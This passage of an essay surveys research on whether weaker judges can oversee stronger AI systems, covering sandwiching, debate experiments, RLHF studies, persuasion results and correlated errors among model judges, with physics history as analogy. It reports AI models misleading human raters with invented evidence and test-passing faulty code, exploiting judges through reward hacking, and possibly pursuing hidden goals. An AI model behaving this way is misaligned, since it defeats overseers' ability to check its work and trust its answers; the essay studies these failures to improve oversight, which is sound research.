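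The expert in the sketch at least understands what is wrong. Wentworth points out that such a client could easily have hired someone equally clueless, or someone happy to hide the problems, because recognising an expert takes some expertise. Trial and error does not help a client who cannot see that the work has failed. His main remedy is for clients to learn the subject themselves, and he expects even partial knowledge to be useful.

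Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, makes a similar objection about training. He argues that people can train a system to produce a solution if they can recognise one, but that otherwise the training rewards whatever exploits their mistakes. He imagines a foundation that expects human-level AI around 2050 and holds an essay contest on what it is getting wrong. The judges always give the prize to someone who reassures them. Yudkowsky asks how the foundation could use their verdicts to train a system that would tell it the truth.

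Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of AI safety via debate, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that in practical research "verification is much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". For example, most people can tell whether a refrigerator keeps food cold, even though they could not build one.

Wentworth later traced most of his disagreements with Christiano to this point, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He thinks most things in his house are worse than they should be, in ways he did not notice when he bought them. A shopper cannot write a test for which refrigerator best serves their long-term values. A company that orders software from a contractor may find that specifying what it wants precisely enough for a computer to check takes as much work as writing the software.

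Christiano and Wentworth are partly defending different claims. Checking a refrigerator can be far easier than building one, but the check can still miss a fault that matters. To delegate safely, the buyer must be able to check every property whose failure would be a disaster, and Christiano's rule that checking is generally easier than building does not guarantee that. But Wentworth's examples of household goods do not show that such properties cannot be checked, because few shoppers try very hard.

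A buyer can also refuse any work whose quality is not obvious. For example, no method can determine for every computer program whether it ever stops, but a customer who needs a program that stops can insist on one simple enough that it clearly does. This policy keeps out much bad work, but the panel of 1899 would have used it to reject the answer about quanta.

Christiano concedes to the sceptics that although engineers usually learn from failures, failures may not force AI companies to solve alignment until it is too late. The companies can probably build valuable products without solving it. He expects people to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the highest-level questions.

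In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) examine what could go wrong when AI systems do alignment research, even if those systems are not trying to deceive anyone. They focus on tasks that have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding how much an experiment on a weaker, safer model reveals about a more powerful one. Another is combining many pieces of evidence into one estimate of how likely the next model is to be secretly pursuing a goal of its own.

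They give the example of ten papers that all suggest the next model is safe but share an assumption nobody has noticed. Suppose the chance that the model has a hidden goal starts at 50% and each paper halves the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers provide no evidence, the chance is about 5%. Treating the papers as independent would therefore understate the risk by a factor of about 50, even if each paper were correct given its assumptions.

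Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to find than errors in human research. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. AI systems may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, an AI system doing research might name a test for hidden goals "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

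The paper uses the ether as an example of unreliable human judgement, and says physicists accepted it without supporting evidence. This is unfair to the physicists, who had strong evidence that light is a wave and could not see how a wave could travel without a medium. The paper's main point is still sound. Physicists could be wrong about the ether without serious harm while they tested it, but developers who wrongly conclude that a powerful AI system is safe may release it, and the result could be catastrophic before anyone finds the mistake. The argument would be much weaker for a system that developers could release gradually and withdraw if it misbehaved.

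### Right and wrong in degrees

One reply to the sceptics is that answers are rarely just right or wrong. Relativity replaced Newton's mechanics, but engineers still use Newton's formula for the energy of a moving body, ½mv². Einstein's formula is

K = mc²(1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1) ≈ ½mv²(1 + ¾v²/c²),

where the approximation holds at speeds well below the speed of light, c. The Earth travels round the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, or one ten-thousandth of c. At that speed, v²/c² is one part in a hundred million. Newton's formula is too low by three quarters of that, or about one part in 133 million.

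| Speed | Shortfall in Newton's kinetic energy |
|---|---|
| 30 kilometres per second | 0.00000075% |
| 10% of the speed of light | 0.75% |
| 50% of the speed of light | 19% |
| 90% of the speed of light | 69% |

A judge could therefore require a new theory to match the old one, within experimental precision, wherever experimenters have tested the old one well. Niels Bohr used a similar requirement as a guide in developing his quantum theory of the atom. The panel of 1899 could have applied it without believing in quanta. Planck's formula nearly matches Wien's where oven radiation was easiest to measure, so the first machine's formula would have passed. A design for a perpetual motion machine would have failed, because it contradicts a vast number of energy measurements.

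Many wrong answers would also pass, including the second machine's claim about an undetectable effect of the ether. Abraham's and Lorentz's theories of the electron both agree with Newton's mechanics at low speeds but disagree with each other at high speeds, so matching Newton does not help in choosing between them.

The requirement can also count against a right answer that is incomplete. In 1905 nobody could explain interference, a thoroughly tested effect, with Einstein's light quanta. Physicists worked out how the two fit together only in the 1920s. A careful judge could accurately have marked Einstein's proposal as unfinished instead of wrong.

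### What survives a change of theory

The British philosopher John Worrall argued in 1989 that more than numbers can survive. He defended structural realism, the view that successful theories are often right about how things are related even when they are wrong about what those things are. Fresnel calculated how much light a glass surface reflects by treating light as vibrations of an elastic ether. For light that strikes ordinary glass head-on, his equations give

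((1.5 − 1) / (1.5 + 1))² = 4%,

where 1.5 is the factor by which glass slows light. Later physicists described light as changing electric and magnetic fields, and derived the same equations.

Worrall's example weakens Laudan's argument, because the ether is on Laudan's list but physicists still use equations that Fresnel derived from it. Worrall acknowledged that the case is unusual, since most old equations survive only as approximations, as Newton's do. It is also much easier to identify which part of a theory survived than to predict which part will. In 1899 many physicists would have considered the ether one of the safest parts of their theories.

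Einstein's theory seems closer to the truth than Newton's, even if both are false. Popper proposed a definition of "closer to the truth" in the early 1960s. By his definition, theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if A implies every true statement that B implies, B implies every false statement that A implies, and the two theories differ in at least one consequence.

In 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another false theory. Suppose A is false, so that it implies some false statement *f*. If A is to be closer to the truth than B, it has to improve on B in at least one of two ways:

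- A implies a true statement *t* that B does not. Then A also implies "*t* and *f*", which is false. B does not imply this, since it would then imply *t*. So A has a false consequence that B lacks.
- A avoids a false statement *g* that B implies. Then B also implies "*g* or not *f*", which is true because *f* is false. A does not imply this, since together with *f* it would give *g*. So B has a true consequence that A lacks.

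Either improvement therefore breaks another part of the definition.

Miller showed that counting mistakes, a seemingly simple alternative, can give different results in different vocabularies. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. Call weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. The table describes this weather and two forecasts of it in both vocabularies.

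| | Ordinary words | New words |
|---|---|---|
| The actual weather | hot, rainy, windy | hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan |
| First forecast | cold, rainy, windy (1 mistake) | cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan (3 mistakes) |
| Second forecast | cold, dry, still (3 mistakes) | cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan (1 mistake) |

Most people would say that rain is a real feature of the weather and "Minnesotan" is a contrived one, but that distinction is hard to turn into a general rule. A judge can avoid the difficulty by naming the quantities that matter, and the precision required, before seeing any answers. Physicists could do this for heat radiation in 1899 because supporters and critics of Wien's law wanted to predict the same readings.

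### Questions with nothing to match

The reply that right and wrong come in degrees does not help with questions where there are no well-tested results for a new answer to match. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses the term "conceptual research" for work that people cannot evaluate by experiment before they have to rely on it, and that formal proof does little to help them evaluate. Relativity introduced new concepts, but it was not conceptual research by this definition because its predictions were testable. In a discussion of the essay, Carlsmith writes that people have a better record of evaluating work in sciences such as physics and biology than in philosophy and futurism.

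Many questions in moral philosophy are of this kind. A judge could require a new moral theory to agree with the verdicts that nearly everyone accepts, but nobody has tested those verdicts as physicists tested Newton's mechanics. Aristotle argued that some people are slaves by nature, and most free Greeks of his time took slavery for granted. A judge at that time who required agreement with accepted verdicts would have rejected the claim that slavery is wrong. A formal proof can show that a conclusion follows from its premises, but philosophers usually disagree about the premises.

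Long-range strategy has a similar problem. A judge can record predictions about any consequences that a plan for the next century will have within five years, but success in those years may be little evidence of how the plan will do in the other 95. Two theories can likewise agree to within one part in 133 million at 30 kilometres per second and differ by a factor of three at 90% of the speed of light.

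Carlsmith is still cautiously optimistic about alignment. He suspects that developers can build AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts without first making major conceptual advances that cannot be tested. Those systems could then run many experiments to improve the methods people use to check AI work, including conceptual work.

A commenter on the essay argued that a person can usually check an AI system's report that a theory is missing something, but cannot confirm a report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith answered that people face much the same problem when they ask AI systems for better ways to build AI, and he expects economic incentives to help solve it in other sciences. However, developers can measure whether a new design makes a model more efficient, and they have no comparable measurement for a theory of ethics or a plan for the next century.

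## Can a weaker judge catch a stronger system's mistakes?

Christiano and Wentworth disagree about how well people can check work they could not have done themselves. Researchers can test part of this disagreement by asking people to judge answers from a system with more knowledge than they have, then comparing their verdicts with the truth.

A judge who multiplies Cole's factors or runs a Lean kernel doesn't have to resist a clever argument, because no argument can change the result. Most questions have no such check, so checking works as a general method only if judges who know less than the system can still tell good work from persuasive bad work. Supporters of checking expect that they can, given the right help, while sceptics expect judges to do worse as the gap between judge and system grows. People who rely on current knowledge or on later results would rather not judge by the argument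 at all.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, a late 2025 essay by a researcher at Anthropic, says that overseeing a smarter system is hard because the overseer has no way to obtain ground truth. It adds that people could still understand what the models of the time were doing by reviewing their work directly. A year later, models produce some work that people can't review this way. The Lean project on finite simple groups has 43 million lines, too many for anyone to review directly, so mathematicians rely on programs to check the proof.

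### Sandwiching

To measure how well judges do, researchers need questions that the judges can't answer but somebody else can. Ajeya Cotra proposed a design for this, called sandwiching, in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it and tried it out. Researchers pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model by any method they like, without consulting the experts or anything written on the subject. The experts grade the outcome only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. If it is poor, the researchers change the method and start again, hoping to find one that works the first time without experts.

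Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has learned from a great deal of sound research, but also from discredited studies and uninformed social media posts. Cotra asks whether people with no medical training can get it to give only good advice if doctors don't see the results until the end.

Bowman and colleagues began with a simpler experiment, in which an existing answer key replaced the experts and participants could only chat with the model. Five people answered 100 exam questions from MMLU, and another five answered 100 questions about stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes for each. People using the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided, so they must have rejected some of its mistakes while learning from its correct answers.

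Every study of this kind needs someone who knows the truth, either an expert or the person who wrote the answer key. Researchers can hide the truth from the judge, but they can't measure the judge's accuracy on a question that nobody can answer. They have to assume that the gap between a layperson and an expert resembles the gap between an expert and a system that surpasses every expert.

### Debates about a hidden story

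In theory, a weak judge can do well by watching two strong systems argue. The first experiment to find a clear benefit on a realistic task used human debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) gave judges a question about a science fiction story and two possible answers, but not the story. Two debaters who had read the story argued for opposing answers. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser who argued for a randomly chosen answer, a setup researchers call consultancy.

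Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after a consultancy, even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. In consultancies, advisers who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40% of the time. When judges were wrong after a consultancy, about half the time they had not gotten the adviser to reveal a key piece of evidence, which an opponent would have had a strong reason to quote.

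When GPT-4 replaced the human speakers, debate no longer helped, partly because the model was bad at arguing for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it argued alone for the wrong answer and only 74% when it argued alone for the right one. Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported much better results from AI debaters on the same kind of question.

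| Experiment | Judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human speakers | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 speaking | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI speakers | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, AI speakers | AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also made the speakers more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. This made the AI judges more accurate when two speakers debated, but less accurate when they heard from a lone adviser. Both sides in a debate gain the extra skill, and in this experiment it helped the side with the right answer more.

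The hidden story contributed a lot to these results. The judge can rely on genuine quotations from it. Without them, as Khan and colleagues point out, the debater with the wrong answer could invent a story in which it is right. Hiding the text also leaves a lot of room for the judge's accuracy to improve, since a judge who hasn't read it can do little more than guess.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate and consultancy on nine tasks, three of which involved an article hidden from the judge. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro was the speaker, and the judges were mostly weaker models. Debate beat consultancy throughout. On the three tasks with a hidden article, all but the weakest judge also did better with a debate than by answering alone, and better still when they read the article themselves. On tasks in mathematics, science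 and logic, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate helped a little or not at all, and the weakest judge did better without it. Debate conveyed evidence well but did much less to make up for a judge's weaker reasoning.

The panel of 1899 would have faced both situations. A debater could have told it about Beckmann's long-wavelength measurements, which were already a year old and counted against Wien's law, but could not have quoted any comparable evidence for quanta.

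Kenton and colleagues also let the speaker choose its side, which is closer to ordinary use. Without an opponent, the speaker was about as convincing when it had chosen the wrong answer as when it had chosen the right one. With an opponent, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but also rejected a few more of the right ones. This can make the judge less accurate overall when the speaker is usually right. On the tasks with nothing hidden, the speaker chose correctly 84% of the time. At that rate, if an opponent helped the judge catch an extra 20% of the wrong answers but made it reject an extra 5% of the right ones, the judge would gain about three correct verdicts per 100 questions and lose about four.

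### Newer debates with nothing hidden

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who can see everything. A strong model answered programming problems and visual logic puzzles, a second copy of it criticised or endorsed each answer, and a weaker model gave the verdict. The researchers scored the verdicts, giving equal weight to recognising right answers and recognising wrong ones. In three of five pairs of models, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher after a debate than after hearing only the model that had produced the answer. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

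One of the successful pairs had a wide gap in ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro could solve 62.5% of the puzzles, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, could solve only 12.5%. In the pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judges also tended to stop checking once a critic had given its argument. In one pair, the judge had done its own checking for 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but for only 16% to 31% with one. Since the two faults occurred together, and in only two pairs, we can't tell from this experiment which mattered more.

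Where debate helped, it mainly reduced false acceptances, by 7 to 10 points, and barely changed false rejections. A single criticism produced nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing. However, a research plan is harder for a judge to test step by step than a program or a puzzle solution.

The judges in the story experiments also had no prior opinions, because the stories were fiction, whereas the physicists of 1899 had strong ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose ten scientific and technological topics and arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about their topic, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Each judge then read a short debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a more specific claim. Accuracy on that claim rose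 from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser made no real difference (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The group started below 50%, so a debate that left everyone confused and guessing would have raised its score to about 50%. Only the remaining 7.6 points would have required the judges to learn something, and with about 100 people in each condition, a difference that size could be due to chance. Two other findings are more encouraging. Across the conditions with debates, judges were right 61% of the time overall but 74% of the time when they rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Groups that voted after the debate, with votes weighted by confidence, improved from 45.8% to 65.3%.

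AI judges gave mixed results. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while that of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to hold the false belief, scored 13% before the debate and 8% after it. That result may be weak evidence about real convictions, since a model told to believe something may just be following instructions.

These experiments all used models that were already trained, although the original proposal was to train systems through debate. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested such training with an AI judge supplying the rewards. Without debate, a system trained by an AI judge can learn to exploit the judge's errors, so its answers improve for a while and then get worse. With debate, the judge stayed accurate, and the system's performance reached a higher peak and did not later decline. But Carro and colleagues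 cite another 2026 experiment in which training with a weaker judge improved mathematical reasoning and also taught the debaters to exploit the judge.

Debate may also reward answers that are easier to defend than the correct one. In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) imagine a debater that has to name the most likely next word in a document. It may get the answer from thousands of statistical patterns that it can't put into words. If a less likely word is easier to defend, the debater has a reason to choose it.

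### Training on human approval

Most chatbots learn from people's ratings without any debate. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects the people who judge the models. They trained small models to answer questions about stories and to write programs, then asked people whether the answers were correct. The judges had three minutes for each story question, with the story in front of them, and ten minutes for each program, which they could run.

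Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but people approved of their answers more often. The table shows how often people accepted incorrect answers to questions that a model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the rewards | Rise in approval | False acceptance before | False acceptance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, model of people's verdicts on similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
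| Stories, model of general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

In a pilot study, judges typically wrote two or three simple tests for each program, so Wen and colleagues imitated this by rewarding the model for passing the two easiest tests available. After training, its faulty programs often passed every test the judges wrote, and they were harder to read. On story questions, the trained models invented more convincing evidence and contradicted themselves less. The judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after training than on those written before, so they weren't being lazy.

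A 2026 re-analysis, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the training. It reports that the code cut each story off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), when a typical story has several thousand. An AI check of the excerpts suggested that 86% to 88% of them lacked the information needed to answer the question. The program that assigned the rewards received none of the story. The rewards could therefore only teach the model to give convincing answers, and it had little chance of learning to give correct ones.

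The critics fixed one of the three settings, which used story questions and rewards based on general preferences. They supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and let it reason step by step. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

The missing text doesn't fully explain the original result. When the critics cut the stories again and kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising rewards and falling accuracy did not return. The critics did not repeat the tests with human judges or re-run the other two settings. The programming task had a milder form of the same fault, with about 30% of the problem descriptions cut short.

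People did accept more wrong answers from the trained models, even though the training was faulty. The re-analysis undermines the claim that ordinary, competent training would have the same effect. But the faulty set-up may be more relevant than a competent one to judging answers at the limit of knowledge, because its rewards came from a judge that had no way to know which answer was right. A panel rating answers about quanta in 1899 would have been in the same position. The model usually lacked the information too, however, so the experiment doesn't show that a system that knows the truth would learn to hide it.

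### Finding faults and being persuaded

A judge who can't find a mistake alone might ask an AI model to look for it. In 2022 William Saunders and colleagues showed people a model's criticisms of summaries, and the people found about 50% more flaws than they did unaided. The later version of FindTheFlaws, by Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), tested models on more specialised work, using long solutions in medicine, science, mathematics, law and programming in which experts had marked the errors. The models had to classify each solution as sound or flawed and identify the error in any flawed one. The table shows how often the best model and human experts identified the right error.

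| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Explanations about surgery, sentence by sentence | 82% | 85% |
| Mistaken arguments about whether a program works | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

The medical result makes the model look better than it should, because it compares the model with one clinician on questions where several clinicians had settled the reference answer. On surgery, the model did about as well as the majority of three clinicians. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones are considerably stronger.

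Models and people both had the most trouble finding mistakes when the conclusion was right but the reasoning was wrong. Mathematicians had missed a mistake of this kind in the published proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Mistakes are easier to find when the judge knows the correct answer. On a set of hard science problems, the best model identified the first error in 69% of flawed solutions, while o3 did so in 79% when it was also given the correct solution. When an answer goes beyond current knowledge, the judge has no correct solution to compare it with.

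The judge also has to avoid being talked into a mistake. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, even when the human experts chose the issue, researched it beforehand and could earn a £1,000 bonus. The AI systems' advantage came mainly from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that had to write at human speed and length.

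The experiments measured how persuasive each side was, not whether people ended up closer to the truth. A persuasive system can use the same skill to explain a correct answer, but a judge who hears only that system should treat feeling convinced as weak evidence, because a wrong answer might have produced that feeling too. The AI had no opponent, and Khan and colleagues found that judges became less accurate as advisers without opponents became more persuasive. The result is also a reason to limit how much each side can write. Most debate experiments already do this, and Carro and colleagues allowed only 100 words per turn.

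### Widening the gap step by step

To settle the question, researchers would have to measure how a judge's accuracy changes as the system gets further ahead, using questions whose answers they know and the judge doesn't. The Elo scale from chess offers one way to measure the gap. If two players' ratings differ by D points, the stronger one should win a share

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

of their games, which is 76% for a gap of 200 points and 91% for a gap of 400. Researchers could start with an equal judge and system and widen the gap by 200 points at a time. If accuracy levels off well above what the judge achieves alone, that would support the view that checking can work generally. If it keeps falling towards chance, the sceptics are right, and the curve would show how large a gap a judge can manage.

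Elasky and colleagues cite an early study from 2025 in which Joshua Engels and colleagues measured oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden faults in code. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in strength between overseer and system, but success fell in all four games as the overseen system became stronger. In another early study, Kenton and colleagues used judges of different strengths, and the weakest one gained nothing from debate. It may have been too weak to follow the arguments, so a single poor result at a wide gap doesn't show where the decline begins.

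A convincing experiment would have to train the system at each step to win the judge's approval, because an untrained system may not have found the judge's weaknesses. It would report false acceptances and false rejections separately, and it would include true answers that contradict what the judge believes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 88% to 86%, it would also need more than 4,000 verdicts at each step, about 40 times as many as Carro and colleagues had in each condition.

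The questions should also include some on which the surprising answer is usually wrong, because most debate experiments give the judge two answers that are equally likely to be right. With the 0.5% base rate from the earlier example, a surprising answer chosen by a judge who is right 88% of the time would still have only about a 4% chance of being true.

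## Do judges and the systems they judge make the same mistakes?

In many of the debate experiments, both speakers were copies of one model, and the judge was often another model trained on much the same text. If all three share a false belief, neither speaker challenges it and the judge has no reason to doubt it. Shared mistakes also affect the other ways of judging. A system that repeats an answer key's errors is marked correct, and sources that agree may all have learned the same mistake. A good track record can mislead if the people who decide how each question turned out share the source's assumptions. The sceptics worry about a right answer that nobody recognises, which would mean that every judge had made the same mistake.

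### What a panel is worth

A panel's average is usually better than one member's opinion because some of the members' errors cancel. How many cancel depends on the correlation between them, ρ. It is 0 if one judge's errors give no information about another's, and 1 if the errors always coincide. If each judge's errors have variance σ² (a measure of their spread), the average of *n* judges has variance

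σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

With independent errors this would be σ²/n, so the panel is worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The table gives this effective number for panels of different sizes.

| Judges on the panel | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 20 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

If the correlation between judges is ρ, the effective number of independent judges never exceeds 1/ρ, no matter how many judges are added. At a correlation of 0.3, 20 judges are equivalent to about three independent judges, and adding 80 more raises that number by only about a quarter.

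Correlation also weakens a second opinion. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that two judges both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each accepts. If each accepts 10%, two independent judges will both accept 1%. At a correlation of 0.3 they will both accept 3.7%, so the second judge stops fewer than two thirds of the first one's false acceptances instead of nine tenths.

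### Physical constants and their stated errors

Physicists can check old measurements against much more accurate modern ones. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff, 2012; first published in 1986) did this for the fundamental constants and found that the stated uncertainties were repeatedly too small. In 1941, for example, the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value is about 299,792, so his figure was off by about four times its stated uncertainty.

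*Systematic errors in physical constants* (Youden, 1961) gives one likely reason. A laboratory often estimates its error from a series of observations made under carefully controlled conditions. Such a series shows how much the readings scatter, but not whether a fault affects all of them equally.

The physicist Richard Feynman described such a fault in measurements of the electron's charge. Millikan had measured the charge by watching charged oil drops move through air, but his result was slightly too low because he used a wrong figure for the air's viscosity. According to Feynman, later results rose only gradually, because physicists looked harder for mistakes when a value was far above Millikan's than when it was close.

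SciPython's *Measurements of the electron charge over time* (2021) compares this story with published values. The table shows some of these values in units of 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs. The modern value is 1.6022.

| Year | Source | Method | Value | Distance from the modern value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Millikan | Oil drops | 1.5920 ± 0.0030 | 3.4 too low |
| 1928 | Wadlund | X-rays | 1.5924 ± 0.0023 | 4.3 too low |
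| 1929 | Birge | Review of others' results | 1.5911 ± 0.0016 | 6.9 too low |
| 1929 | Bäcklin | X-rays | 1.5988 ± 0.0048 | 0.7 too low |
| 1931 | Bearden | X-rays | 1.6031 ± 0.0010 | 0.9 too high |
| 1936 | Bäcklin and Flemberg | Oil drops | 1.5850 ± 0.0027 | 6.4 too low |
| 1951 | DuMond and Cohen | Review of others' results | 1.60185 ± 0.00002 | 14 too low |

The values for the electron's charge stayed near Millikan's until 1929 and reached the modern one, within the stated error, by 1931, rather than creeping upwards. The change came from a new method, in which experimenters used X-rays to measure the spacing of atoms in a crystal, worked out Avogadro's number from it, and divided a known total charge by that number. Unlike the oil-drop method, this calculation doesn't use the viscosity of air. One pair of experimenters who still used oil drops got a value in 1936 that was even lower than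 Millikan's.

Feynman may still have been right about how physicists treated unwelcome results. Wadlund's value is suspiciously close to Millikan's, and Jeng's *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* describes other cases in which physicists' beliefs biased their results. But one value is little evidence. The records support the simpler conclusion that repeating an experiment more carefully does not correct an error in a number that every repetition uses.

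### How often language models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both missed, though Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

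They then used the answers of each company's best model as the answer key for all the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it shared some of their mistakes, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked some of their right answers wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity as

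(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected figure is what two models of the same accuracy would reach if their mistakes were unrelated. On four-option questions, two such models that are each right 90% of the time would agree on about 81%. If they agree on 90%, their similarity is 0.46. (The published measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.) Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. The more accurate groups were more alike.

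They also had nine models judge written answers from 39 other models without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves (a correlation of 0.84). This was partly because better models were also more similar to the judges, but with accuracy held constant, each judge still showed a correlation between 0.35 and 0.65. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

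Those models are now old, but newer studies have found similar results. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted the majority answer of 100 people as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Their majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and about 94% for a simulated panel with independent errors. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one would be expected if their errors had been independent. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time.

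Many of these sentence pairs are ambiguous, but the panel was still worth only 2.7 judges on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 judges on tests of this kind. That comparison favours people because their majority defined the right answer, so a mistake most of them shared would have counted as correct.

Pooling answers from several models can even be less accurate than using the best model alone. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions, so the vote missed some that at least one model had answered correctly.

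### When the fault is in the key

Some of these shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong. If an answer key is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, a researcher who trusts the key will record a shared error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a question that all four models answered with D, although the key listed B. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models gave the same answer to one question, and it was marked wrong. Nobody can tell from the scores alone whether the models shared a misconception or the key was wrong.

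Faulty answer keys can also make accurate models seem more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 6% of four-option questions and two models make unrelated mistakes. If each model is right 70% of the time, then when both are marked wrong, they will have given the same answer 44% of the time, compared with 33% if the key had no errors. If each is right 90% of the time, that figure rises to 79%, because most of the shared answers marked wrong are actually correct. Part of the reported rise in similarity among better models could therefore come from faulty keys.

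Label errors can't explain all of the overlap in models' mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models on simple statements, such as claims that one number is larger than another. The labels on these statements contain almost no errors, yet the models' mistakes still had a correlation of 0.28. Researchers could settle how much of the trend is real by repeating the comparison on questions that experts have rechecked without seeing the models' answers.

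### Errors that average out and errors that a learner copies

Shared mistakes also matter in training. A learner can recover from many wrong labels if the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled one. The network was still more than 90% accurate.

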